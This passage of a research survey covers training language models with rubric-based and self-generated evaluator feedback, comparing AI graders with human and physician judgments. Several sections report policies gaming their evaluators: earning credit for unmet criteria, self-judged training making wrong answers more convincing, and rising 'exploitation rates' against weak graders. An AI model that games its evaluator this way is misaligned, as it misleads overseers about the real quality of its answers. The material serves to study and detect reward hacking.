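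Small differences between the averages may also mean little. EvoLM's average fell to 66.5 when the judge had four billion parameters instead of 1.7 billion. An earlier version, *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, reported 70.0 with a judge of 0.6 billion parameters. The later paper reports 67.9 with a judge of that size and a somewhat different reward. The safest reading is that an eight-billion-parameter model can write training rubrics about as useful as GPT-4.1's, at least when a very small judge applies them.

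### Criteria written after seeing the answers

EvoLM's rubric writer is given only the question, so its criteria may miss the differences between the policy's actual answers. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes a method that first gives the rubric writer a group of the policy's answers. If they all recommend about 150 mEq, the writer can leave out the dose and include a criterion for explaining the danger of overcorrection.

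Part of the rubric writer's reward is for splitting the group. If a share *v* of the answers meets a criterion, the criterion contributes

v × (1 − v)

which is highest when half the answers meet it and zero when all or none do. The reward averages this over the criteria, according to their weights.

This formula doesn't account for which answers are better. If four of eight answers prescribe 150 mEq and four prescribe 780, the criteria "recommends 150" and "recommends 780" both contribute 0.25. The researchers therefore add a second reward based on Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked answers to each prompt. The rubric writer writes criteria for the policy's own answers without seeing the ranked ones. A frozen verifier then applies those criteria to the ranked answers, and the reward is higher when the scores reproduce the ranking. The rankings thus add new information about quality to the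 training loop. *J-Zero* (2026) also adds such information, since its abstract mentions predefined preference pairs, despite the phrase "from Zero Data" in its title.

Removing the ranked data lowered scores less than this argument suggests. On six tests of ranking answers, the rubric writer averaged 58.1% with both rewards, 56.9% without the ranked data and 52.7% without the reward for splitting. Perhaps the model already tends to write criteria that favor the better answer. The tests may also overstate the benefit of the reward for splitting. Before training, the model scored 36.4% on a test with pairs of answers, where guessing would give 50%, so ties presumably count as errors. A rubric writer could then raise its score just by producing fewer ties.

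Training a Qwen3-8B policy with rewards from the trained rubric writer raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 38.5% to 67.1%. A policy trained on fixed rubrics from a model with 235 billion weights reached 58.5%. In a second round of training, updated rubrics improved the policy more than rubrics from the previous round's writer did on all four writing and conversation benchmarks.

Rewarding agreement between outputs is no safer than rewarding differences, because outputs can agree and all be wrong. For example, sixteen answers could all prescribe 780 mEq. In *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026), one model both writes research reports and evaluates them, and its evaluator role is rewarded for choosing rubrics that make the reports more consistent.

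### Tying the criteria to known answers

Self-written criteria are easier to check in mathematics, where the correct answers are known. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLCER, a method that has a model write criteria for its own reasoning, such as avoiding tangents, and uses the correct final answers to decide which criteria to keep.

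The model attempts a problem several times and writes criteria after reading its attempts. A separate frozen verifier marks whether each attempt meets each criterion. The method keeps a criterion only if some attempts meet it and others don't, and if meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with getting the final answer right. Suppose four of eight attempts are correct. A criterion met by three correct attempts and one wrong attempt has a correlation of 0.5, so it is kept. If two correct and two wrong attempts meet it, the correlation is zero and it is dropped. The model earns one reward for its final answer and another for meeting the kept criteria. It also earns a reward for writing criteria, which is higher when a larger share of them are kept.

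The larger of two models averaged 48.3 on seven benchmarks, compared with 46.9 when trained on final answers alone. The smaller model averaged 42.9, compared with 42.1. The gains were modest, and the larger model got worse on the medical questions. Sheng and colleagues also removed the reward for final answers and found that the self-written criteria alone still improved the model's mathematics, while random scores did not. However, they still used the correct answers to help select the criteria.

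This filter can keep a criterion that correlates with correct answers without causing them. For example, it may keep one that favours short reasoning because the model writes more when it can't solve a problem. The filter also can't evaluate criteria on problems where every attempt fails, since there is no correlation to compute, and these are the problems where the model most needs to improve.

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) adds evidence for using verified outcomes. A four-billion-parameter model wrote criteria for parts of a larger task and graded its own work. Training it to write criteria that matched verified success raised its average success rate from 72.3% to 74.8%, slightly above the 73.1% it reached with the much larger Kimi model as the evaluator. Rewarding criteria only for spreading out the scores made performance worse. DynamicRubric's ablation had the opposite result,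 but it measured how well rubrics ranked answers, not whether an agent completed its tasks.

### Training the evaluator on its own judgments

An evaluator can also learn from itself while the criteria stay fixed. *RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge that reads an answer and a rubric, then gives its reasoning and a yes or no for each criterion. A copy of the same model then scores that reasoning against general rules for good evaluation, and the judge receives this score as its reward. The copy receives the judge's new weights after every update.

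The first design failed because the checker, like the judge, answered yes or no, so an update that made the judge more likely to say yes had the same effect on the checker. The reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698, but the judge's accuracy barely changed, from 72.9% to 73.0%. When the checker instead gave a score from 0 to 4, the reward rose from 0.484 to 0.656 and accuracy rose from 72.4% to 78.7%.

Even the working version stops helping eventually. To find the right moment, Liu and colleagues used 100 prompts with human-verified marks on difficult criteria. Every ten steps they computed

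validity = (judge's accuracy + 2 × (1 − checker's average error)) ÷ 3

The checker's error counts double because training depends on the difference between two of its scores, and both can be wrong. For the main model, Qwen3.5-9B, validity peaked around step 130:

| Test of the judge | Before training | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult criteria on the 100 verified prompts | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
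| Full rubrics on similar prompts | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| HealthBench, agreement with physicians | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Summaries, correlation with human ratings | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

After step 130 the checker became less accurate, so the judge learned from worse rewards and its abilities outside the difficult criteria declined. Anyone who watched only the first row would have kept training.

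The warning applies most clearly to this one model. The larger Qwen3.6-27B lost little by continuing and improved on one benchmark. Liu and colleagues also conclude that a checker learning along with the judge is better than a fixed external one, but their results are mixed. With a fixed 27-billion-parameter checker, the judge did much worse on HealthBench (79.8%) but better on the summaries (0.471) and slightly better at comparing pairs of answers.

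The method uses human labels to choose which checkpoint of the judge to keep, but not to compute the reward. This brings in outside information with little data, since 100 prompts are enough to choose among checkpoints but far too few to train on. Choosing among checkpoints can't correct a mistake that they all share.

### What laboratories disclose

Among released models, the best-known example of self-grading is Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI put out in July 2025. *Kimi K2* describes the main challenge as training on tasks that a program can't check, such as research reports, alongside tasks that it can, such as mathematics. K2 graded its own answers on the tasks that a program can't check.

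*How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), a commentator's account, reports that Moonshot first taught K2 to judge answers using public and in-house preference data. K2 then answered a wide range of prompts, and another instance of it, the critic, compared pairs of answers against three predefined rubrics. The core rubric covered qualities such as clarity and relevance. A secondary summary, *kimi K2*, adds that the critic kept adjusting its rubric weights based on results on checkable tasks. So K2 graded its own answers, but it did not write the main criteria or learn to judge entirely on its own.

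In the clearest newer disclosure, researchers applied DynamicRubric to an 80-billion-parameter model that answers queries in WeChat Search, which belongs to the Chinese company Tencent. The model now serves all of the feature's traffic, tens of millions of requests a day. In a test with live users, it produced statistically significant increases in the number of searches, time spent and positive user behaviour, but the researchers withheld the figures for business reasons.

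This shows that the method works at scale without driving users away. It is weaker evidence that answers improved, because people may search more when they are satisfied or when the first answer failed them. The comparison was with the previous production model, so it also can't separate the effect of changing rubrics from the effect of other training. The researchers say that fresh ranked examples keep the feedback pointed in the right direction, so this loop still depends on outside data in production.

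Staff at other large companies are studying such loops. Meituan's LongCat team worked on RecurSE and ByteDance's Seed team worked on RLCER, but both papers report experiments on open-weight models, not on the companies' products.

### The circularity objection

The case for these loops rests on the generator-verifier gap, which would let a model learn from its own judgments something that its typical answers lack. Two results support this. In the experiment by Motwani and colleagues, models picked out their own better stories. In a test on health questions, the small judge's rankings with EvoLM's rubrics matched those from physicians' rubrics on 58.4% of answer pairs, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4.1's rubrics. Guessing would give 50%, so EvoLM's rubrics captured a little of what physicians value.

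The objection to self-grading is that a model's judgments and answers come from the same weights and so share the same mistakes. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this on school mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B answered the problems, judged its own answers without a reference and was trained towards those it accepted. Zhou checked the answers against a key that was not used in training. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

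In a control run, Zhou rewarded agreement with the answer key instead. Accuracy rose by about three points and the inflation disappeared, which shows that self-judging had caused it. Self-judged training also made the wrong answers more convincing to other models. Gemma-3-12B accepted 76% of the wrong answers before training and 92% afterwards. A panel of three models from different families, all of which had to agree, accepted 55%, up from 44%. Adding judges therefore helps only to a limited extent, because different models accept many of the same wrong answers.

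The low accuracy was partly Zhou's doing. The required answer format suppressed the model's reasoning, deliberately leaving it plenty of room for error. The gap between acceptance and accuracy can never exceed the share of wrong answers:

share accepted − share correct ≤ 1 − share correct

At 20% accuracy the gap can be at most 80 points, and it was about 74. When the model could reason before answering, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was only about 9 points. Self-grading is therefore least dangerous where the model is already competent, but developers have the most reason to want it on hard tasks without reference answers, where the danger is greatest.

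Zhou found that a judge asked to recompute the solution while looking at the proposed answer still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer first cut this to 1.2%, even when it could see the proposed answer. The judge continued to reject wrong answers when Zhou used this procedure to supply the training reward.

Zhou's judges had no rubrics, but the finding is relevant to when a model should write its criteria. EvoLM's rubric writer sets its criteria, such as an area of 144, before it sees any answers. DynamicRubric's writer reads the answers first, which helps it find subtle differences but may also let a persuasive mistake shape the criteria. The ranked examples offer some protection against this.

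Committing to an answer first worked so well in Zhou's experiment because the judge, when allowed to reason, could solve about 93% of the problems that the policy had got wrong. A model whose best answer is 780 mEq would commit to that figure, then use its rubric to mark down the safer answer until something outside the loop corrected it.

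## How evaluator feedback differs from human feedback

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of answers, and a reward model trained on their choices scores the policy's answers. A machine therefore does most of the grading in both methods. However, the reward model learns from thousands of choices that usually come without reasons, while the evaluator uses a written rubric.

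| | Human feedback | Evaluator with a private rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Standard applied | The grader's own, shaped by any guidelines | The rubric author's, as the evaluator reads it |
| Written down? | Partly, if at all | Yes, except where a vague criterion leaves the evaluator to fill the gap |
| Usual form | A choice between two answers, sometimes a comment | Marks that a program turns into a score, sometimes a critique |
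| Practical volume | Tens of thousands of judgments in a large project | A million or more |
| Consistency | Varies between people and from day to day | Steadier, but sensitive to the wording of its instructions |
| Open to inspection | Graders can explain a choice, though not always accurately | Anyone with the rubric can check the marks, but not what produced them |
| Typical errors | Often scattered | Often the same mistake many times |

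The main reason to use an evaluator is that it can grade far more answers than people can. Bhattarai and colleagues used 2,048 answers per update. A physician who took five minutes to grade each one would need about 170 hours for a single update, and a training run often takes a hundred updates or more. The experts who judged research plans for Goel and colleagues made only 300 comparisons.

### Human judgment moves upstream

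An evaluator rarely replaces human judgment altogether, because people usually supply it earlier, in the rubric or in the reference answers behind it. In *ClinAlign* (2026), a method for training medical models, clinicians first choose the better of two answers to a health question, and a language model drafts 7 to 20 criteria based on that choice. Physicians then comment on the draft, and the model rewrites it.

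Who writes the rubric can matter a great deal. In *RubricBench* (2026), judges were at best 50-something percent accurate (in the high 50s) with model-written rubrics and about 85% accurate with human-written ones. On safety questions, the figures were roughly 25–30% and more than 90%. The benchmark measures accuracy against human standards, so it probably favours human-written rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues found no such gap when a model wrote rubrics from reference answers, but they count good reference answers as a form of expert input.

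The evaluator's feedback also reflects the limits of whoever wrote the rubric. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan because many of the original criteria assume another country's emergency numbers, drugs or guidelines. They compared the adapted rubrics with a plain translation. On the criteria whose wording had changed, switching rubrics changed 17.7% of the evaluator's verdicts, while regrading alone changed 7.3%. Under the translated rubrics, good advice for a Japanese patient could lose points even if the evaluator applied every criterion correctly.

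### Scattered mistakes and repeated ones

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) sums up a common view that human feedback is "high-noise, low-bias", while AI feedback is low-noise and high-bias. When tired graders give undeserved points at random, the errors partly cancel over thousands of answers. But an evaluator that gives undeserved points to every long answer trains the policy to write long answers.

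Human feedback can be unreliable. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators graded model answers over three rounds. They tended to reward dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible, and they merged separate criteria into a few overall impressions. People also may not know their own choices well. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators didn't notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences.

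An evaluator's consistency depends on keeping its instructions the same. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of three commercial programs that write up doctors' appointments. Changing only the evaluator's instructions raised the share of suspected errors that it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

### Criteria that people discover by grading

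A rubric can contain only what its author thought of, and people often discover what they want by looking at outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports this from a study of nine people who build products with language models. They used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and checks automatic tests against the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades.

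The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out their criteria by grading. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift and saw two kinds of it. Five of the nine participants added criteria after seeing an unexpected kind of bad output, and five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants at first rejected any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most entities were proper nouns.

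Some criteria also had more than one meaning. Every participant wanted outputs without hashtags, but one meant that the model should ignore "#Nike" entirely, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same test, a check for the hash character, and the results matched only the second person's grades. A criterion in a private rubric can be ambiguous in the same way without its author noticing.

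In this small study, eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria matched what they wanted, which suggests that much of a standard can be written in advance. But Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the rest, because people adjusted their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a changed model produces different outputs. Training changes the model, so its later answers may have faults that nobody had seen when the rubric was written.

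Later studies also found people revising their criteria. *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024) followed 15 practitioners at one company; some made their criteria more specific as they worked, and others made them more general. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports revisions by language models as well as people, and raises the question of whether the new criteria reflect a better understanding of what people want or merely fit the particular outputs reviewed. If they merely fit those outputs, a rubric written in advance loses less than criteria drift suggests.

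Turning a standard into criteria can also leave parts of it out. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) describes earlier work on clinical notes that discarded clinicians' feedback if it didn't fit a yes-or-no question. The paper's own method breaks such feedback into smaller parts that a judge can check.

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) tests whether a rubric captures its author's judgment. Clinicians read three to five machine-written notes about a patient, pick the best and worst, and then write a rubric, which an automatic scorer applies to the same notes. If the scorer doesn't consistently rank the best note above the worst, the rubric is missing something or the scorer can't apply it. The method makes use of criteria drift because the clinicians see the notes before writing the rubric, but success on those few notes doesn't guarantee success on new ones.

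### How often physicians and evaluators agree

HealthBench has the largest set of expert judgments on rubric criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments, in which 186 physicians marked whether an answer met a criterion. At least two physicians marked each of the 29,511 cases, and they disagreed on 22.5% of them. OpenAI's analysis found 55% to 75% agreement, both between physicians and between physicians and the evaluator, GPT-4.1.

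Simple percentages can mislead here because the physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. An evaluator that marked everything as met would agree with 77% of their marks. Researchers therefore prefer macro F1, which computes a score for "met" and another for "not met" and averages the two:

F1 = 2 × correct marks ÷ (2 × correct marks + false marks + missed cases)

The evaluator that always outputs "met" scores about 0.87 on the first and 0 on the second, averaging about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on 3,000 of the judged examples, where GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 and physicians compared with one another scored 0.681. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 on the full set and physicians scored 0.672.

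An evaluator can beat this human benchmark without being a better judge than a physician. Suppose each physician departs from the common view at random in 13% of cases. Two physicians would then agree about 77% of the time (0.87² + 0.13²), which is close to the observed rate. An evaluator that always gave the common view would agree with each physician 87% of the time. One that agreed with physicians only as often as they agree with each other would depart from the common view as often as a single physician does. But training would use this one evaluator for every answer, so any habitual mistakes would not average out.

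Individual strictness explained little of the variation in physicians' marks. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of it and the criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case or noise, and Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't separate the two because no physician graded the same case twice. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was. Clearer questions might therefore remove some disagreement, though ambiguous or missing information explained only about 3% of it.

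People agree more easily on a rubric than on how to apply it. The two physicians who reviewed each of the Japanese rubrics both approved 93.6% of the criteria without changes. But when they independently judged whether an answer met the criteria, they agreed only 75.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. Agreement also depends on the kind of criterion. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), three people applied checklists to 100 pairs of answers with an overall kappa of 0.619, but agreement was weak on matters of style, both among the people and between them and the judge.

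### What agreement on criteria leaves open

The HealthBench agreement figures cover only 34 general criteria that physicians agreed on, while most of the benchmark's criteria each apply to a single conversation. *MeditronFO* reports that Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the specific criteria and stricter on the general ones. Good agreement on the general criteria is therefore little evidence that an evaluator can apply a specific one, such as "recommends about 150 mEq".

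High agreement can also hide the most important errors. Abou Mrad and colleagues give a constructed example of 100 clinical notes, five of which are dangerous because they omit an emergency instruction. A judge that passes all five and wrongly fails five good notes still agrees with the clinicians on 90% of the notes.

Even perfect agreement on every criterion would not show that the overall ranking is right. A physician and an evaluator could give identical marks to the two bicarbonate answers discussed earlier, and the weighted sum would still rank the answer with the dangerous dose first. The agreement figure also would not show if the rubric lacked a criterion about the dose.

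Language models and human experts can disagree much more when they judge whole answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), medical specialists and language models made the same head-to-head comparisons between AI systems. The models generally agreed with the specialists about which system was best, but not about the order of the others. The study measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. GPT-5.5 averaged −0.200, partly because it favoured its own answers, and a group of models averaged −0.067.

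Experts don't always provide a reliable standard for comparing feedback. In *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026), clinicians did not reliably agree on which of two pieces of machine-written feedback for therapists was better. They rated both highly, so the two may have been about equally good.

### Grading the feedback itself

A machine's scores can agree with a person's without its written comments being as good. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) compared human and machine comments in an introductory programming course, where students explained in plain English what short pieces of Python code do. Nine teaching assistants each commented on 30 of 90 student answers, and OpenAI's o1 commented on all 90, for a total of 360 comments.

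Three of the researchers graded the comments without knowing who had written them. They gave each comment 0 to 2 points on each of five criteria: acknowledging what the student got right, identifying a mistake, giving useful guidance, not revealing the answer, and reading like natural conversation. The assistants and the model received guidelines on all five criteria.

The model averaged 8.50 out of 10. The nine assistants' averages ranged from 5.97 to 9.63, with a mean of about 7.9, and two of them scored higher than the model. The model was more dependable, with 79% of its comments scoring at least 8, compared with 62% of the assistants'. Every assistant sometimes wrote a better comment than the model. Length may explain part of the result, since the model averaged 61 words and the best assistant averaged 65, while six assistants averaged fewer than 30.

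The weakest assistant typically wrote "Incorrect answer" and then gave the solution, much as some of the critiques in Song and colleagues' experiments did.

The model o1 could write useful comments, but it was less good at grading them. Using the same rubric, it gave the same mark as a given researcher about 70% of the time, while two researchers gave the same mark about 80% of the time. Its grading was also biased, with higher scores for its own comments than the researchers gave and lower scores for the assistants' comments.

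The comments date from late 2024, when o1 was a leading model, and the assistants had no special training in writing feedback. Chen and colleagues graded the comments but did not test whether students learned more from the better ones.

### Few direct comparisons of training

The clearest way to compare human and AI feedback is to train one copy of a policy on each and have people judge the results. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* describes a 2024 study that did this with preferences between pairs of answers. People showed no statistically significant preference between the two policies' summaries or helpful dialogue, and they rated the policy trained on AI feedback as more harmless. This is encouraging for AI feedback, but the study covered general preferences, not detailed rubrics on specialist questions.

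In medicine, where rubric training is common, Abou Mrad and colleagues looked at several models trained on judges' scores. None of the studies had isolated the effect of replacing clinicians' labels with a judge's and assessed it prospectively with independent clinical measures. *ClinAlign* came closest. It compared physician-revised rubrics with automatic drafts, but only on benchmarks. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose training two models that differ only in the source of their labels, and deciding in advance how much worse the judge-trained model can be and still be acceptable.

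The evidence about training the evaluator on human judgments is better. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected people's preferences about where advertisements should appear in a chatbot's answers. Before training on these choices, Qwen3-8B was the weakest judge tested. Afterwards, it predicted them significantly better than much larger models given only instructions. The written rubric was explicit, so the choices evidently contained something it did not convey. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), a modest open-weight model trained on a small number of physician scores per task agreed with physicians as well as they agreed with one another.

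### An expert who corrects the evaluator

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026), an expert criticises a small number of outputs, a weaker evaluator learns from the critiques, and that evaluator grades the remaining outputs. The experiments used a frontier model in place of a human expert.

They tried two tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. Claude Haiku 4.5 planned a first experiment for research proposals on AI alignment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The weaker evaluator started as the same model as the policy. To find out how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 graded outputs and raised the expert's average score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured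 how much of that gain each cheaper method recovered:

share recovered = gain with the weaker evaluator ÷ gain with the expert's own scores

| How the weaker evaluator learned from the expert | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| It didn't, and used only the expert's grading prompt | 8% | 39% |
| A rubric in its prompt, written from the critiques | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
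| Fine-tuning on full critiques, smaller budgets | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on full critiques, largest budget | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

In the rubric method, the expert model read ten outputs with its own grades and the weaker evaluator's, then wrote a rubric to correct the differences. Ye and Benton generated several such rubrics and kept the three whose scores best matched the expert's. Every 50 training steps, the expert graded 100 new outputs. A noticeable drop in the average grade meant that the policy had begun to exploit the evaluator, so the expert wrote new rubrics.

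The first rubric helped the story writer, but later revisions added little. For the research plans, rubrics did no better than the original grading prompt. Most of the expert's samples went into choosing rubrics and watching for exploitation rather than writing the rubrics.

Fine-tuning changed the evaluator's weights instead. In each round, the evaluator learned to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores, the policy trained against it for several hundred steps, and the expert then criticised new outputs for the next round. The critiques were essential. When the evaluator learned only from the expert's scores, the policy exploited it within 200 steps in every round, even with as much data as the largest budget allowed. In another test, the evaluator learned as much from critiques alone as from critiques with scores. This is useful when the expert is a person, because people may find it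 easier to explain a fault than to choose between a score of 71 and one of 74.

Fresh critiques also mattered. Ye and Benton retrained the story writer from scratch with evaluators from different rounds. Training with evaluators from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gain, but training with the one that had seen only the untrained policy's stories did not. Criteria drift would lead us to expect this, although here the evaluator needed to see the new outputs.

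Human experts might be less consistent than Claude and would certainly be slower. Even the smallest fine-tuning budget for stories began with 3,000 critiques, which would take a person 500 hours at ten minutes each. The experiments cover two tasks, with only one or two runs per method. Claude, which played the expert, also scored the final results, so recovering 100% means Claude scored the policy as highly as one trained directly on its scores. Model judges sometimes rate AI prose above the work of expert writers, and Ye and Benton did not ask human readers which stories they preferred.

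## Two ways a rising rubric score can mislead

A policy's rubric score can rise during training without its answers getting better. The evaluator may give points for criteria that the answers don't meet. It may also mark every criterion correctly, but with an incomplete rubric, so the answers get worse in ways that no criterion covers.

Suppose an answer to the bicarbonate question never explains why the first correction is only partial, but the evaluator awards the four points for that explanation anyway. This is an evaluator error, and a better evaluator would withhold the points. Now suppose another answer meets every criterion and then adds a page of false statements about kidney disease. No criterion penalises false statements, so even a better evaluator would give this answer full marks.

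The score alone doesn't reveal which problem a policy has. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to measure the two separately.

### Four training runs and three reference judges

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science questions from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written rubrics. In each field, one run used a weak evaluator, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Measured against the reference judges, the strong evaluator makes fewer than half as many marking errors as the weak one.

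The reference judges were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They come from three companies, so a quirk of one company's models is less likely to determine the result. They graded checkpoints of each policy on 300 questions, using the same rubrics and grading instructions as the evaluator. Each judge matched the shared verdict of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria.

While choosing evaluators, the researchers also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Goel and colleagues had used to grade the model's own research plans. It gave undeserved credit on 37% of medical criteria and 31% of science criteria. It may have done better for Goel and colleagues, who had added guidelines to make it stricter.

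### Credit for criteria that every judge rejects

The main measure of evaluator error is the exploitation rate. It looks only at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the evaluator starts to mark as met during a given stretch of training:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the evaluator newly credits three criteria of the bicarbonate rubric, with weights 4, 3 and 3. If all three judges reject only the first, the rate is 4/10, or 40%. If two of the judges also reject the second, the rate stays at 40%, because the measure is cautious and counts a criterion as rejected only when all three judges reject it.

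| | Weak evaluator | Strong evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the weak medical run, nearly two thirds of the new credit went to criteria that no reference judge accepted. The rate ignores credit from earlier in training, so it doesn't show how much of the policy's total score was false. Early on, an evaluator's ordinary mistakes probably make up a large share of the marks that change from unmet to met, so the high starting values are less alarming than they look. The rise during training is a better sign that the policy was learning to exploit the evaluator.

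In the medical run with the weak evaluator, the reference judges' score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the evaluator's own score kept rising to the end. HealthBench scores, graded by GPT-4.1, followed a similar pattern. The weak run peaked at 29.3% and ended at 27.7%, losing about a fifth of its gain, while the strong run peaked at 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. Training too long against the weak evaluator wasted effort and did some damage, but by both measures the policy still ended better than it started.

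Each run took about a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, so the researchers did only one per setting, and a repeat might give somewhat different figures. However, policies with 14 and 32 billion weights also started near 39% in medicine and rose by about 25 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run or to a weakness of small policies.

*Rubric Dropout* reports the same divergence with different models. The policy was Qwen3-8B, the evaluator was again GPT-4o-mini, and the reference judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6. On hard HealthBench questions, the evaluator's score climbed to 72%, while the reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. In science, the reference judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. The paper points out that a fixed bias can't explain the divergence. If GPT-4o-mini always gave 20 points too many, the two scores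 would rise and fall together, 20 points apart. This argument assumes that the reference judge's errors stay constant while the policy's style changes.

#### How far to trust the reference judges

Mahmoud and colleagues checked the graders against medical and science experts, using answers from older models. The measure was again macro-F1, here out of 100:

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
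| Weak evaluator | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| Strong evaluator | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| The three reference judges | 79.7 to 80.9 | 79.4 to 81.3 |

The strong evaluator agreed with the experts about as well as the reference judges did. The weak evaluator was clearly worse, though by only about four to seven points. Some of the 15% to 28% "exploitation" in the strong runs may therefore be disagreement between equally good graders. The high and rising rates in the weak runs are harder to explain this way.

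The judges could also share mistakes, which a unanimity rule wouldn't remove. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four model judges were all more lenient than the stricter clinician on a sample of 50 items, and combining their verdicts didn't make them more valid. If the reference judges here were lenient in the same way, the measured exploitation rate would be too low. Strong judges can also disagree. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, average scores differed by up to 17 points when Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 graded the same answers with the same rubric.

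### Three ways to misread a criterion

To find out how the evaluators went wrong, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the criteria that an evaluator had credited and all three judges had rejected. For each one, it wrote a sentence about what the evaluator had failed to enforce. A smaller model then sorted the sentences. Most of the recurring errors fell into three groups:

- The evaluator accepts part of a compound criterion. For example, it checks only the arithmetic in a bicarbonate answer and not the required note about reducing the dose. Similarly, a criterion may ask for at least three symptoms and earn credit when the answer lists two.
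- The evaluator treats something implied as if the answer had stated it. "Give 150 mEq, then repeat the blood test" suggests that the partial correction is deliberate, but it doesn't explain why.
- The evaluator checks the topic instead of the claim. One medical criterion requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. An answer that mentions only a general increase in blood volume covers the topic without making the claim.

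The grading instructions already required the evaluator to withhold credit if any part of a criterion was unmet, so a plain warning was not enough. Marking one criterion per call didn't help much either. On the medical questions, it changed agreement with the experts by less than 1.5 points.

The instructions for this sorting told GPT-5.4 that the evaluator had been fooled, so it could never conclude that the judges were too strict. This matters most for implied content, where reasonable graders differ. The experts who read research plans for Goel and colleagues often gave credit for imperfect attempts that a panel of models rejected. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a more controlled approach, injecting known biases into the evaluator.

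### Comparing the policy with itself

Three frontier models are expensive to run at every checkpoint, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They call it the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, the policy answers a set of questions with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then compute the probability of each of those answers under the same policy, with and without the rubric:

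gap = average of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question, rubric)]

The gap is normally negative because the policy is more likely to write such answers when it can read the criteria. Suppose a typical token in one of them has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.3 without it. The difference between the logarithms is about −0.51, and it shrinks to about −0.22 if training raises the 0.3 to 0.4. A gap closer to zero means the policy has become more likely to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

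This can show when to stop because the answers written with the rubric are a good target that changes little during training. In the weak medical run, the reference judges scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout, while the unaided answers never scored above 0.38. A policy that is learning to meet the criteria should give those answers increasing probability. If it is only learning phrases that satisfy a careless evaluator, there is no reason for the gap to keep closing, and it may widen again.

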